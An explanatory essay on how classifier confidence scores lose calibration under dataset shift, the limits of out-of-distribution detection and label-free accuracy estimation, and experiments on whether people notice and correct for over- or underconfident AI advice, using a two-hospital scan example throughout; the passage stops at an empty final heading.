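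Some other designs tend to become less certain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to the training examples. As an input moves away from those examples, the network's probabilities approach an even split across the classes. Gaussian processes estimate a range of functions that could fit the training data, and this range typically widens where there is no data. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that Gaussian processes always gave high uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs, but Monte Carlo dropout did not always do so.

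### From distorted photographs to real changes of scanner

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE across all the distorted versions. A quarter of them had an ECE above the figure in the "upper quartile" columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
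|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on clean photographs did not reliably predict good calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling still helped on the distorted photographs, but on advertising-click data it raised the median error from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles were the most robust overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

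Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes in images when a hospital replaces its scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight datasets with natural shifts. Four of the datasets were medical (mammograms, tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs), and the other four contained wildlife or everyday images.

For single models, the most effective correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out cases used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary cases worked well. This improved calibration under shift on all eight datasets, and ordinary temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. This is probably because no class fits a texture, so the fitting procedure penalises high confidence on textures and produces a higher temperature,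 which applies to every input.

That would also explain why calibration on familiar data got worse on several datasets. In the two-hospital example, suppose a higher temperature, applied at both hospitals, lowers the displayed 95% to 87%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 7 at hospital B, where accuracy is 80%, but a gap of 8 points appears at hospital A, where the original 95% was correct.

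Developers can also discourage high confidence during training. Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises very concentrated predictions. When the scores were not corrected after training, combining the two methods halved ECE under shift on two of the everyday datasets, compared with ordinary training, and gave the lowest error of any training method on seven of the eight datasets. Neither method was as consistent on its own. When the researchers did correct the scores, no training method consistently beat ordinary training.

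Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models. Both benefits held whichever correction the researchers used. Ensembles were best calibrated under shift when each member was corrected before averaging, and adding textures often made their calibration worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the textures may have pushed it too low.

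### Satellite images under cloud

A harsher test shows that these methods may achieve little when accuracy collapses. Researchers are adapting foundation models for satellite and aerial images to tasks such as mapping floods and landslides. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared 16 pretrained models, some built for such images and others general-purpose. They left each model unchanged, trained a simple classification layer on top, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

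On clear images the two groups were equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 3.4% and 3.8%. At the third grade of cloud, average accuracy across all 16 models fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all of them became overconfident. ECE reached 40.0% for the models built for satellite and aerial images and 24.1% for the general-purpose ones. After temperature scaling, the figures were 40.3% and 25.1%. Lehmann and colleagues had fitted the temperature on clear images, which had little calibration error to correct, so the fit did not account for the effects of cloud.

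Ensembles helped only partly, and not for every model. For one model, Prithvi, they lowered ECE by 2.6 percentage points at the third grade of cloud but raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth. These results are not a fair test of full deep ensembles, because all five members used the same frozen model and differed only in the final layer. Their predictions could therefore differ from one another much less than those of the separately trained networks of 2019.

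The researchers also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, after abandoning a first version that gave unstable results. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud, at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clear images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. Someone who mostly works with clear images would therefore have less reliable scores most of the time, in exchange for more reliable ones under severe cloud.

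Buyers cannot avoid the problem by choosing the model that is best calibrated on clear images. The rank correlation between calibration on clear images and calibration at the third grade of cloud was only 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Models pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than the others under every type and grade of corruption, but they also differed in size and design, so the pretraining data may not be the cause. All the corruptions were synthetic, and models with all layers fine-tuned might behave differently.

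### An unfamiliar input is not always an error

If the confidence score cannot be trusted on unfamiliar inputs, a separate warning might help. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags inputs whose scores pass a threshold. Some detectors flag inputs to which the classifier gives a low confidence score. Others measure how far an input's features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, lie from those of the training examples. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training features vary in each direction.

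Even a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar scans can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. Suppose it flags all 200 scans from hospital B as unfamiliar and none from hospital A. The classifier is right on 160 of the scans from B and wrong on 10 of those from A. A clinician deciding whether to recheck a scan needs to know whether the answer is likely to be wrong, but the detector only shows which hospital the scan came from.

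*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the further objection that common detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. A confidence-based detector measures how uncertain the classifier is between the classes it knows. The classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image and confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, a network trained to separate cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat.

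Their experiments support this. Confidence-based detectors set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Detectors based on features can fail too. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for cats and dogs largely overlapped.

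The usual fixes also have limits. The members of an ensemble disagree less as the training set grows, because they become more certain of the same solution, but collecting more familiar data does not eliminate unfamiliar inputs. Adding a "none of the above" class worked only for new objects that resembled the examples chosen for it. A network with cups and skyscrapers in that class recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters. Training a network to be unsure about outliers improved detection on most tests but lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar classes by more than 10%. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this loss because they used textures to adjust only the temperature, which does not change the classifier's answers.

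Li and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Some unfamiliar inputs are easy to detect. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits separated digits from greyscale photographs by confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.996. Some of the failures Li and colleagues count may also be harmless. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and confidence-based detectors then classified more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of those examples correctly, and a user who cares about errors would not want an alarm on every one.

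The objection is much stronger for classes absent from the training data, because every answer the model gives for them is wrong and every missed warning leaves an error undetected. The absence of a flag is then weak evidence that a scan is safe to accept. Li and colleagues themselves recommend building models that can handle a new scanner and using detection only for inputs the model cannot classify.

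### Reducing confidence with distance

Some newer methods use distance from the training data to adjust the confidence score instead of raising an alarm. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) adds a small network to a finished classifier. The network converts each input's Mahalanobis distance into a weight between 0 and 1. This weight determines how much the final prediction relies on the classifier's raw scores and how much on a fallback prediction that developers choose in advance. By default, the fallback comes from the classifier's average output on its training data. The design guarantees that the classifier's influence never rises with distance and eventually disappears, which removes the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described.

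Ziomek and colleagues tested TrustMix on photographs with the strongest artificial distortions. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, ECE was 28.8% without correction, 22.5% with temperature scaling and 19.2% with TrustMix. The last two were statistically indistinguishable over three runs, and an average gap of 19 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is far too large for a clinic. TrustMix did better with a transformer trained on ImageNet, where its ECE on distorted photographs was 2.1%, against 2.8% without correction and 10.1% with temperature scaling. That model was probably underconfident on clear photographs. If so, temperature scaling raised its confidence, which improved calibration on clear photographs but worsened it on distorted ones. TrustMix improved calibration on clear photographs without worsening it on distorted ones.

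The method depends on three conditions. First, distance has to be related to error. The rank correlation between distance and the model's loss was 0.32 to 0.49 for photographs, but only 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power. Second, the held-out cases must include some fairly unusual ones, since removing the most distant cases usually harmed performance under shift much more than removing the same number at random. Third, the fallback has to be sensible for the new setting, which no amount of training data can guarantee.

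Measuring distance from the training data also doesn't help when only the frequency of conditions has changed. At the screening clinic, each X-ray looks like one from the training set, so TrustMix would leave the classifier's score almost unchanged, even though half of the classifier's "pneumonia" answers are wrong. The models built for satellite and aerial images were the most overconfident, yet their internal features changed least when the researchers corrupted the images. Any method that relies on changes in those features may therefore react too weakly in these models.

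### Why accuracy at a new site cannot be read from unlabelled data

A hospital usually has plenty of scans and confidence scores long before it has confirmed diagnoses. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can, in general, estimate a classifier's accuracy from such data alone. Even with perfect knowledge of the training data and of the inputs at the new site, the hospital could determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only by making an assumption about how the new site differs from the training data that settles how labels depend on inputs there.

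A small example shows why. Suppose a classifier answers "diseased" whenever a scan contains a shadow and "healthy" otherwise. In the training data, 500 of 1,000 patients were ill. The shadow appeared in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones. So 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy, and the classifier correctly displays these figures as its confidence. At a new hospital, 360 of 1,000 scans contain a shadow. Two explanations fit equally well:

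| | A shadow still means a 75% chance of disease | Only 100 patients are ill, but the disease looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 360 | 360 |
| Of these, diseased | 270 | 90 |
| Scans without a shadow | 640 | 640 |
| Of these, healthy | 560 | 630 |
| Right answers out of 1,000 | 830 | 720 |

The first explanation is covariate shift and the second is label shift. The scans and scores are identical in both, and the average confidence is 83%. But a "diseased, 75%" answer is right 75% of the time under covariate shift and only 25% of the time under label shift. The hospital cannot work out which explanation is true from the unlabelled scans alone.

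A check that finds no change in the images does not show that the uncertainty estimates are still reliable. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a shift in which the inputs stay the same but the labels become noisier. In a hospital, this could happen if a less reliable laboratory test became the standard for confirming the disease. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that output a set of possible labels.

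Accuracy estimates made without labels can still be useful when their assumptions hold. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy. They then estimate accuracy at a new site as the share of its cases above the same threshold. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. In the shadow example, the method would have to give the same estimate under both explanations, so it would be wrong under at least one.

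These errors can make a classifier look safer than it is. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based estimates tended to understate the true error rate under shift. Its own methods, which compare the distribution of the detector's outputs with the distribution of labels in the training data, were substantially more accurate on radar tasks. They presumably require the true label frequencies to stay close to those in training, because otherwise a detector that correctly registered a change would look faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research in this area has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a shift, and it addresses cases in which the population and the data quality change together.

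A few labels can distinguish between the two explanations, even when thousands of unlabelled scans cannot. If the hospital in the example confirmed the diagnosis for 20 randomly chosen patients with a shadow, it would expect about 15 to have the disease under the first explanation and about 5 under the second.

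## Do users notice when the confidence they see is wrong?

A hospital can check its classifier's confidence scores against a sample of confirmed diagnoses, but a clinician reading a scan usually can't. She can mainly compare the classifier's answer and score with her own opinion of the scan. Several experiments have put people in a similar position, some with accurate scores and some with misleading ones.

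### Accurate scores do not always improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict people's incomes with help from an AI. The AI's confidence scores were well calibrated, and participants used them sensibly, switching to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. But their final decisions were no more accurate than those of people who did not see the scores.

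The researchers' explanation is that people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose there are 100 easy cases, on which the AI is right 90 times and a person 80 times, and 100 hard ones, on which the AI is right 60 times and a person 55 times. The AI correctly displays 90% confidence on the easy cases and 60% on the hard ones. Someone who always follows the AI gets 150 cases right. Someone who follows it on the easy cases but takes over on the hard ones gets 145, because the cases that are hard for the AI are hard for people too. Low confidence is a good reason to doubt the AI's answer, but it doesn't mean the user's own answer is better.

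Joint accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether people understand a score. Later results have also been mixed. According to *Beyond Awareness* (2025), several studies have found that showing users a model's confidence does not guarantee better joint performance or more appropriate reliance.

### An AI that was overconfident by ten percentage points

In the 2024 study that measured trust in an AI's accuracy separately from trust in its confidence score, researchers also asked users directly whether the scores were wrong. In the first experiment, 126 people recruited online decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 70% of the photographs for every participant. The three groups of 42 people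 differed only in the AI's average confidence, which was 60%, 70% or 80%. Individual scores varied by up to 15 percentage points around these averages.

After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of the 42 with the overconfident AI, only roughly 11 (about 26%) recognised that it was overconfident. Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 14.

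The participants had almost no chance of noticing, because nobody told them which practice answers were right. They could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working without the AI were right on about 65% of the photographs. Suppose their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly over the two wrong cities. They would then agree with the AI on about 5.1 photographs out of ten if it was right 70% of the time, and on about 5.6 if it really was right 80% of the time, a difference too small to detect in ten photographs.

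Knowing the right answers would not have helped much over so short a run. An AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. A gap of ten percentage points reaches twice the standard error only after about 100 photographs with known answers. The idea of overconfidence was not too difficult, since most participants in a second experiment recognised the problem when given feedback and an explicit statement about the AI's calibration.

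Users' own confidence may not be an independent check either. In the randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's stated confidence. If users check a high score against how sure they feel, the score may already have changed that feeling.

The unnoticed overconfidence affected decisions on the next 30 photographs. People with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those with the well-calibrated AI. Their accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points from first answer to final answer, compared with 12 points in the well-calibrated group. People with the underconfident AI rejected its right answers more often, and their accuracy also rose less than the well-calibrated group's.

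Participants' ratings of the AI showed little sign of this. Trust in its accuracy averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale in the underconfident group and 5.2 in both the well-calibrated and overconfident groups, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that used a questionnaire to check whether its staff overtrusted a classifier could miss a real difference in their behaviour.

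The overconfident group still benefited from the AI, but less than the well-calibrated group did. If each group started near 65%, the well-calibrated group finished at about 77% and the overconfident group at about 72%, so both did slightly better than the AI alone. "Well calibrated" is also a generous label, because the researchers matched average confidence to average accuracy, which does not ensure that answers displayed at 80% were right 80% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that people fail to notice when scores are too high overall, and that this changes what they do, but it provides less evidence about other kinds of miscalibration.

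### Confident labels on wrong answers

A larger and more recent experiment seems to show a much bigger effect. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which made it a useful adviser because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% without help.

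Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". Fregosi and colleagues used these terms in an unusual way. They called a case calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight cases were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence.

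Calibration in the usual sense is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If 18 of 20 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the puzzle study's definition would still count the two wrong answers as miscalibrated. Any classifier that makes mistakes at 90% confidence will produce such cases, however well calibrated it is. The study's definition is closer to discrimination, since it depends on whether right answers get high confidence and wrong answers get low confidence.

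The two sets of puzzles were also almost certain to produce different scores, because anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do well on the calibrated cases and badly on the miscalibrated ones. The gap of 18 percentage points therefore shows that the labels influenced people. Every participant used the same AI, which mixed both kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure how much a hospital would gain by replacing a badly calibrated classifier with a well-calibrated one.

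For each label, the researchers calculated one index for accepting wrong advice after a correct first answer and another for rejecting correct advice after a wrong first answer. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

| Label on the AI's advice | Giving in to wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
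| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

For wrong advice, the index was 0.46 in miscalibrated cases and 0.14 in calibrated ones. These are the same as the figures for high and low confidence because both comparisons use the same puzzles. Wrong advice counts as miscalibrated only when the label is high and as calibrated only when the label is low.

In this experiment, misplaced high confidence increased overreliance, but people who had started with the right answer still resisted wrong advice more often than they followed it. Misplaced low confidence did more damage, leading to severe underreliance. When the AI was right but its label showed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

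The labels were too inaccurate to justify this much influence. Excluding the medium cases, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one in only 8 of 15 cases. Participants had little chance to discover this because the researchers kept wrong and miscalibrated advice out of the first three puzzles, so that people would not lose trust in the AI too early.

Participants rated the AI's help slightly higher on calibrated cases (2.21 out of 4) than on miscalibrated ones (2.09), although nobody had told them which were which. The difference was statistically significant, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed the miscalibration. There are simpler explanations. People can sometimes recognise the right answer to a puzzle once they see it, and they may then rate the advice as useful whatever its confidence label. Participants also rated high-confidence advice above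 low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), so the calibrated cases would score higher if they carried high-confidence labels more often than the miscalibrated ones.

Another weakness is that every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels. A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer would therefore have skewed the results for just one label. This might be why people gave in to wrong advice slightly less often at medium confidence than at low confidence, which is hard to explain by the labels alone.

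### When a display of uncertainty increases agreement

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) suggests that showing people that a model is unsure may sometimes make them less cautious about its prediction, when it should make them more cautious. In the experiment, 95 people, mainly students and researchers, estimated the monthly rents of flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction.

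One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a curve presented as the model's probability for each possible rent. The curve was either a narrow bell shape with a standard deviation of $80, a wide bell shape with a standard deviation of $250, a lopsided curve, or a curve with two peaks. The researchers drew the curves by hand to get the shapes they wanted to study, so the curves did not show the model's real uncertainty.

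People who saw the narrow curve ended closest to the model's prediction, and people who saw no curve ended furthest away. Even the wide curve did not push people away from the prediction. In the two-peaked curve, the prediction lay between the peaks, at a rent where the curve showed a low probability. People who saw it still ended at least as close to the prediction as those who saw no curve. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can effectively persuade people to agree with a model.

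The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the five groups, each with about 19 people, was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The groups did not differ reliably in how far people moved from their first estimate to their second. The researchers also treated the model's predictions as the true rents when they awarded bonuses for accuracy, so agreeing with the model always counted as correct.

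Estimating a rent also differs from choosing a diagnosis. If a model predicts $2,500 with a wide spread, $2,500 may still be the best available guess, and someone can move their own estimate halfway towards it. A doctor choosing between "pneumonia" and "healthy" has no halfway option. The experiment is a reason to test whether an uncertainty display makes people more cautious, but it does not establish that users of a classifier will ignore a low confidence score.

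### Strong and weak classifiers

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) used real classifiers instead of a scripted AI. They asked 135 Mechanical Turk workers to sort photographs degraded by noise into 16 classes, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each person answered 192 times with help from one of three networks of the same design. The weakest was less accurate than people, the middle one was about as good and the strongest was better. About half the participants saw only the network's top answer. The others saw all 16 classes, with darker green for those the network was more confident in.

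Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the strongest classifier, lowered them by 23% with the weakest, and had no significant effect with the middle one. If people were right 80% of the time without the display, they would be right about 82% of the time with it when using the strongest classifier and about 75% when using the weakest.

Reliance changed in the opposite direction. With the strongest classifier, displaying confidence lowered by 30% the odds that people would change their first answer, apparently because the scores helped them recognise when to keep it. With the weakest, displaying confidence raised those odds by 56% and made people less accurate.

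Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the least accurate classifier's scores misled people because they were also the worst calibrated. They acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of poor calibration and low accuracy. The display may also have mattered, because people in the confidence group saw several possible answers while the others saw only one. Someone might choose a wrong class shaded pale green that they would not otherwise have considered.

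This is the only experiment here in which people certainly had enough information to notice a problem, because they saw the correct answer after every photograph. Across the session, the weakest classifier's confidence display still made them less accurate. But with all three classifiers, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first answers. As in the experiment with city photographs, a misleading confidence display reduced the benefit of the advice but did not eliminate it.

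### From online tasks to a clinic

Nearly all of these participants were lay people, who may have missed problems that an expert would notice because they were weak at the tasks. Disagreement with the classifier is more informative for someone who is usually right. The reader in the two-hospital example, who is right 90% of the time on her own, would disagree with the classifier nearly twice as often at hospital B as at hospital A, and she might well notice. But she would need to know how many disagreements to expect. She would also need to form her own opinion before looking at the classifier's answer, which the experiments required but a busy clinician might not do.

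The AIs in the scripted experiments were wrong on 30% or 50% of cases. In a clinic, errors may be much rarer. Over 20 scans shown with 95% confidence, a clinician at hospital A would encounter about one error and a clinician at hospital B about four. With so few errors, chance could obscure the difference, and some errors may be discovered only months later. But a clinician may use the same classifier for years, while the people in these experiments used theirs for one session.

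The gap between confidence and accuracy can also be much larger than the ten percentage points in the city-photograph experiment. It averaged about 40 points for satellite-image models under heavy cloud. People might notice a gap that large quickly, but none of these experiments tested one.

The stakes were also low, since a wrong answer about a photograph harms nobody. The paper on the city-photograph experiment suggests that people may be more cautious in medicine or military work. A cautious doctor might reject a confident wrong answer, but she might also follow the classifier to avoid blame for overruling it, or order an unnecessary test when its score is low. Experiments with logic puzzles and rents cannot determine which of these responses is most common.

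Scripted errors also lack the patterns of real ones, such as the concentration of errors at hospital A among patients with earlier lung surgery. A radiologist who knows that surgery changes how a lung looks might distrust the score for those patients, even though it is accurate on average. The volunteers had no comparable knowledge of when their AI was likely to fail, so their results cannot show how often professionals use such knowledge to correct a misleading score.

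## Why do people take a confidence score at face value, and can experience correct them?

Most people in the city-photograph experiment accepted the AI's confidence scores. Researchers have tested some explanations for this with AI and others only with human advisers, while the rest are still largely conjecture.

### Confidence as a sign of competence

People tend to assume that a confident adviser knows more, which Price and Stone (2004) called the confidence heuristic. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* describes their three experiments, in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable he seemed.

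Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is often sensible, because the two tend to go together in people, though sometimes only weakly. Clear evidence of errors can override this heuristic. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and they gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. But the match between the adviser's confidence and accuracy had no detectable effect on how far the advice moved participants' estimates, as Stanciu and Fiser (2022) point out in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*.

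People seem to treat AI in much the same way. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the AI's confidence labels strongly influenced people even though the labels poorly predicted whether the AI was right.

The habit is riskier with a classifier than with a human adviser. A doctor will often recognise that she has never seen a disease before and hesitate, whereas a classifier's score can stay high on an unfamiliar case. People used to human advisers may therefore assume that a high score also means the case is familiar. This is a plausible inference from how the scores work. Testing it would require an experiment that varies how closely the cases resemble the training data and tells only some participants about the difference.

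People might also trust a figure like 95% because it looks like a measurement, such as a blood test result. There is little evidence for this either. The puzzle solvers saw confidence stated in words rather than numbers and still followed it, so people don't need a precise number to trust stated confidence, although one may increase their trust.

### Checking takes effort

In a second study, Sah and colleagues made feedback on the adviser's accuracy unavailable or costly. Confident advisers then had more influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's past performance when the adviser was more confident.

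If people treat classifiers the same way, they will check high scores least, so they will be least likely to find the errors that would show a classifier is overconfident. However, the advisers in this study were supposedly human, and the participants were not responsible for anyone's safety.

### When people never learn the outcome

Without feedback, people can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people who get no feedback trust advisers who confidently agree with them. Agreement is good evidence that an answer is right when the two judgements are independent, but much weaker evidence when both tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a radiologist who overlooks faint tumours would see confident agreement from a classifier that also overlooks them, even though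 both are wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing outcomes directly with AI. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from a language model on five of them. Some could discuss each question with it, while others saw only a line stating its answer. The model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

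The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to that answer.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, outcomes shown | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, outcomes hidden | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, outcomes shown | 25% | 6% |
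| Answer only, outcomes hidden | 19% | 16% |

When students did not learn the outcomes, the model's record made no significant difference. The same pattern appeared with bare answers, which are closer to a classifier's output than a discussion is, although these answers carried no confidence score.

Outcome feedback did not help everyone. Among students who discussed the questions with a model that had been right four times, 67% of those who had seen the outcomes gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Learning that an adviser is reliable makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. An accurate classifier makes most of its errors after long runs of right answers, so its users may be misled in the same way.

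In two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the model was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Even after four wrong answers with feedback, 61% of students accepted the model's answer to a question on which they had been unsure.

Most research on human–AI decisions leaves out this kind of feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Such experiments may therefore underestimate what people could learn with longer use.

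Berger and colleagues compared how well each human–AI pair performed with how well the better partner did alone. On this measure, results with feedback were about a third of a standard deviation better than results without it, but the uncertainty range for this difference just included zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

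### How AI advice changes users' confidence in themselves

A user who never learns the outcome may rely on how sure she feels. Li and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* shows that an AI's confidence can change this feeling. In the study, 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, in three rounds of 40 cases. In the middle round, they also saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%. The participants themselves were right only about 64% of the time.

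Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's during the middle round. Without feedback, it stayed closer in the last round, which they completed without the AI. With immediate feedback, the shift was smaller and was no longer statistically significant by the last round. No group completed all three rounds without AI, so practice may have contributed to the change.

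Before the AI appeared, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship disappeared in the later rounds. About three quarters of the participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident.

Li and colleagues found that when an AI acted as an adviser, people whose self-confidence was worse calibrated overrelied on it less and underrelied on it more. They suggest that higher self-confidence led people to keep their own answers. A confident classifier could therefore make a doctor too sure of herself and less willing to accept its corrections. However, these results are correlations, and the task had low stakes.

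Explanations can raise confidence too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students had to infer a missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
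|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, students were right about 34% of the time both before and after the explanation, so the explanation did not help them find the error. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it might have come from considering the same puzzle a third time, since every student saw the explanation last.

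### What 50 answers can teach

People may learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out promptly when the AI is wrong. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw an AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct.

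The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time for everyone, but each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence signal. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Confidence signal | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
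|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, where people received feedback, those who saw the overconfident signal accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave no feedback in the city-photograph experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, and only 26% of people recognised the overconfident AI. Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because Li and Steyvers measured what people did and did not ask them to describe what was wrong with the score. Someone can learn to reject answers with confidence scores below 75% without realising that the AI is overconfident.

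Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these participants treated high and low scores almost alike, so they had stopped relying on the rule that high scores are more trustworthy but had not learned that the reverse was true.

### How the learning model works

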